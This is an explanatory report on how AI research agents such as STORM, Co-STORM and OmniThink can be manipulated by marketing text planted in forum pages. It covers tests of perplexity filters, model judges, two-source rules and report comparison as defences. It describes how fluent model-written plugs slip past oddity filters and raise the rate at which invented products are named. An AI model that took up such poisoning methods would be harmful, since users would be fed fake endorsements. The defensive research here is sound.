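Some commercial products, including OpenAI Deep Research and Claude, already seem to use very little forum content. Zhang and colleagues note that, for the research agents, the cause could be what the search returns, which sources the model selects, or which ones it cites, so the low use doesn't establish that there is a company policy. Reddit also blocks simple automated downloads of its pages.

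### Keeping forums away from some questions

A more selective approach is to exclude forum content from answers about medicine or law but allow it elsewhere. Reddit Answers searches only Reddit, so it would have to refuse those questions.

How much users lose from a ban on forum content depends on which questions it covers. If it covered all medical questions, someone who asks what the weeks after a child's brain surgery were like wouldn't see other parents' accounts. A better rule would ban forum content for questions about facts, such as a safe dose, and allow it for questions about experience. But many people ask both at once. Someone who asks "Is it normal to be this tired on this drug?" needs a medical source on side effects and perhaps other patients' stories as well.

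Google has pulled back from some AI health content, but its reasons are unclear. In January 2026 it removed several AI Overviews after a report found inaccurate health information in them, according to TechSpot. The Guardian reported in March that Google had also dropped "What People Suggest", a search feature that collected health tips from amateurs (relayed in KFF Health News' *Google Quietly Nixes AI Search Feature That Gave Health Tips From Strangers*). Google says it dropped the feature as part of a "broader simplification" of the search page and that the decision had nothing to do with the feature's quality or safety. The removal is therefore poor evidence that Google found crowd-sourced health advice unreliable.

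### Screening what the search returns

An assistant that reads forums can check each piece of text before using it. One established method flags oddly worded text by measuring its perplexity, which is how improbable the words are according to a language model. This works against attacks that insert computer-generated strings of near-gibberish.

Zhang and colleagues tested perplexity and two related measures on 300 snippets with planted text and 300 without, matched for length. They report AUROC, the chance that a measure correctly identifies the snippet with planted text when given one random snippet of each kind. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

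The three measures scored between 0.615 and 0.675, but only when the more fluent snippet was treated as the planted one. GPT-4o-mini wrote the planted lines, which were more fluent than what Reddit users write. A filter for odd wording would therefore tend to remove real comments and keep the advertising. A filter for fluent wording would catch some planted text, but it would also remove comments by people who write well.

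Asking a language model to judge each snippet is more promising, because it can consider what the text says. It also adds a call to the model for every snippet:

| Agent | Extra calls per question, user-generated pages only | Extra calls per question, every page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STORM | 5.3 | 28.4 |
| Co-STORM | 2.1 | 12.5 |
| OmniThink | 1.4 | 5.9 |

Checking only user-generated pages raises the number of calls by 7 to 11%, while checking everything raises it by 33 to 61%. Checking only these pages would miss claims planted elsewhere, like the false quotation from Moldova's parliament that appeared on imitation news sites. With either approach, the cost may rise by less than the number of calls, since judging 25 words takes much less computing than writing a report.

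Zhang and colleagues worked out what this check would cost but didn't test how much planted text it would catch. They also considered training a small, cheap model for the job, but no labelled dataset exists to train it on, and marketers would adapt to whatever it learned. False alarms are also a problem because most posts that mention a brand are honest. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 snippets are planted, and a filter catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It would remove about 50 honest snippets along with the 9 planted ones.

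For each section of its report, OmniThink keeps only the three passages closest in meaning to that section's subject. Zhang and colleagues think this filter is why OmniThink named the planted products less often than the other two agents did. The protection is limited because a marketer can write a comment that closely matches the questions people ask.

### Asking for a second source

An assistant could also state a forum claim as fact only after finding the same claim somewhere else. Suppose a forum's answer to a yes-or-no question is right 80% of the time, a second source is equally reliable, and their errors are independent. The two will agree on 68% of questions, and the answer they agree on will be right 94% of the time. The assistant will have no confirmed answer to the other 32%. If the second source copied the forum, the two would always agree and accuracy would stay at 80%.

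Another thread on the same forum is a poor second source. In one version of the Cornell attack, the researchers added planted text to every page that came up from a chosen subreddit or similar section of a site. STORM named the invented product in 51% of all its reports, compared with 37% when they altered a single page. Co-STORM's rate rose from 31% to 41%, while OmniThink's hardly changed. A two-source rule should therefore require two different sites, though even that isn't always enough. The false story about Chinese cargo planes flying to Iran would have met this requirement because newspapers had repeated it from X.

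For an obscure supplement, a forum may be the only source. Refusing to answer would protect the user from an invented compound but would also hide real reports of side effects. The assistant could instead say that one commenter reported a side effect and that it found no confirmation.

### Writing the answer

Telling readers how many people reported something, and whether they had tried it themselves, takes only a few words and keeps "this worked for me" from turning into a general rule. But an answer that does this can still repeat a false testimonial. STORM's report, for example, said that "some customers" had turned to CancelEase, an invented service. "One comment on Reddit mentions CancelEase" would have given readers more reason to doubt it.

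Showing disagreement can make a weak explanation look as good as a strong one. For example, "owners disagree about whether E15 means a leak or a dead pump" is accurate about the thread, but misleading if the manual makes clear which is right. The assistant has to explain what each side bases its view on, which requires it to judge the evidence. Training can make models less overconfident and less easily swayed by repetition, but most experiments so far have used small models.

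Among these designs, the best results come from looking for objections, as Mukherjee and Hellendoorn's system did with flawed code. This takes an extra search and an extra model call for each answer. It also needs a forum where people object, so it may work less well for a product that only its sellers discuss.

### Checking the finished report

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of planted content in finished reports. They measured how similar in meaning each manipulated report was to a clean report on the same question, with 1 meaning identical. The average for Co-STORM was 0.86, compared with 0.72 between clean reports on different questions about the same topic, so the manipulated reports did not stand out on this measure.

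This standard was lenient, because two reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different questions. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer baseline. But a stricter test might not help much, since one invented restaurant changes very little of a long report.

Comparing the names in two reports, one written with forum content and one without, might work better. The assistant could list every product or business that appears only in the first, then verify each one. The list would include any invented restaurant, along with every real one that only Reddit users know about. Writing the second report would roughly double the cost.

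### What Google tells readers

Google began showing more forum content in its AI answers in May 2026. Budaraju (2026) announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that AI Mode and AI Overviews would preview posts from forums and social media, with the writer's name or handle or the name of the community. Someone who asks how to photograph the northern lights might see quotations from a photography forum and links to the full discussion. These previews preserve the original wording and show its source, which a rewritten summary tends to lose.

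The heading can undo some of that benefit. In Google's sample image, quotations from forums, blogs and Reddit appeared under the title "Expert Advice", according to Engadget's *Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice*. MacRumors' *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* (2026) reports that other answers may use a title such as "Community Perspectives". That title is accurate for a Reddit thread, whereas "Expert Advice" implies that someone has expertise when Google may know only their username.

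Labels can change what readers do. Budaraju says that in early tests, people were significantly more likely to click links marked as coming from their own news subscriptions. She gives no figures, and clicks on a familiar newspaper are weak evidence about whether the label "one Reddit user" would make people more cautious about a drug dose. Readers also have to notice a label. Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reports that Google gives too little prominence to warnings that its medical answers may be wrong, although the company says AI Overviews include guidance on when to seek expert advice.

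Google also treats attempts to manipulate its AI answers as spam. It added this to its written policy on 15 May 2026, though PPC Land (2026) notes that the change clarified existing rules without adding new ones. The policy gives Google grounds to remove a spam site from its results. A planted comment is harder to deal with because it sits on a site that Google wants to keep showing.

Courts may give companies a stronger reason to check what their assistants repeat. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that a Munich court ruled that AI Overviews are Google's own content and held the company directly liable for false claims about a publisher (LG München I, 2026). It also reports that Google plans to appeal and that a Berlin court took a different view days later in a trademark and competition case.
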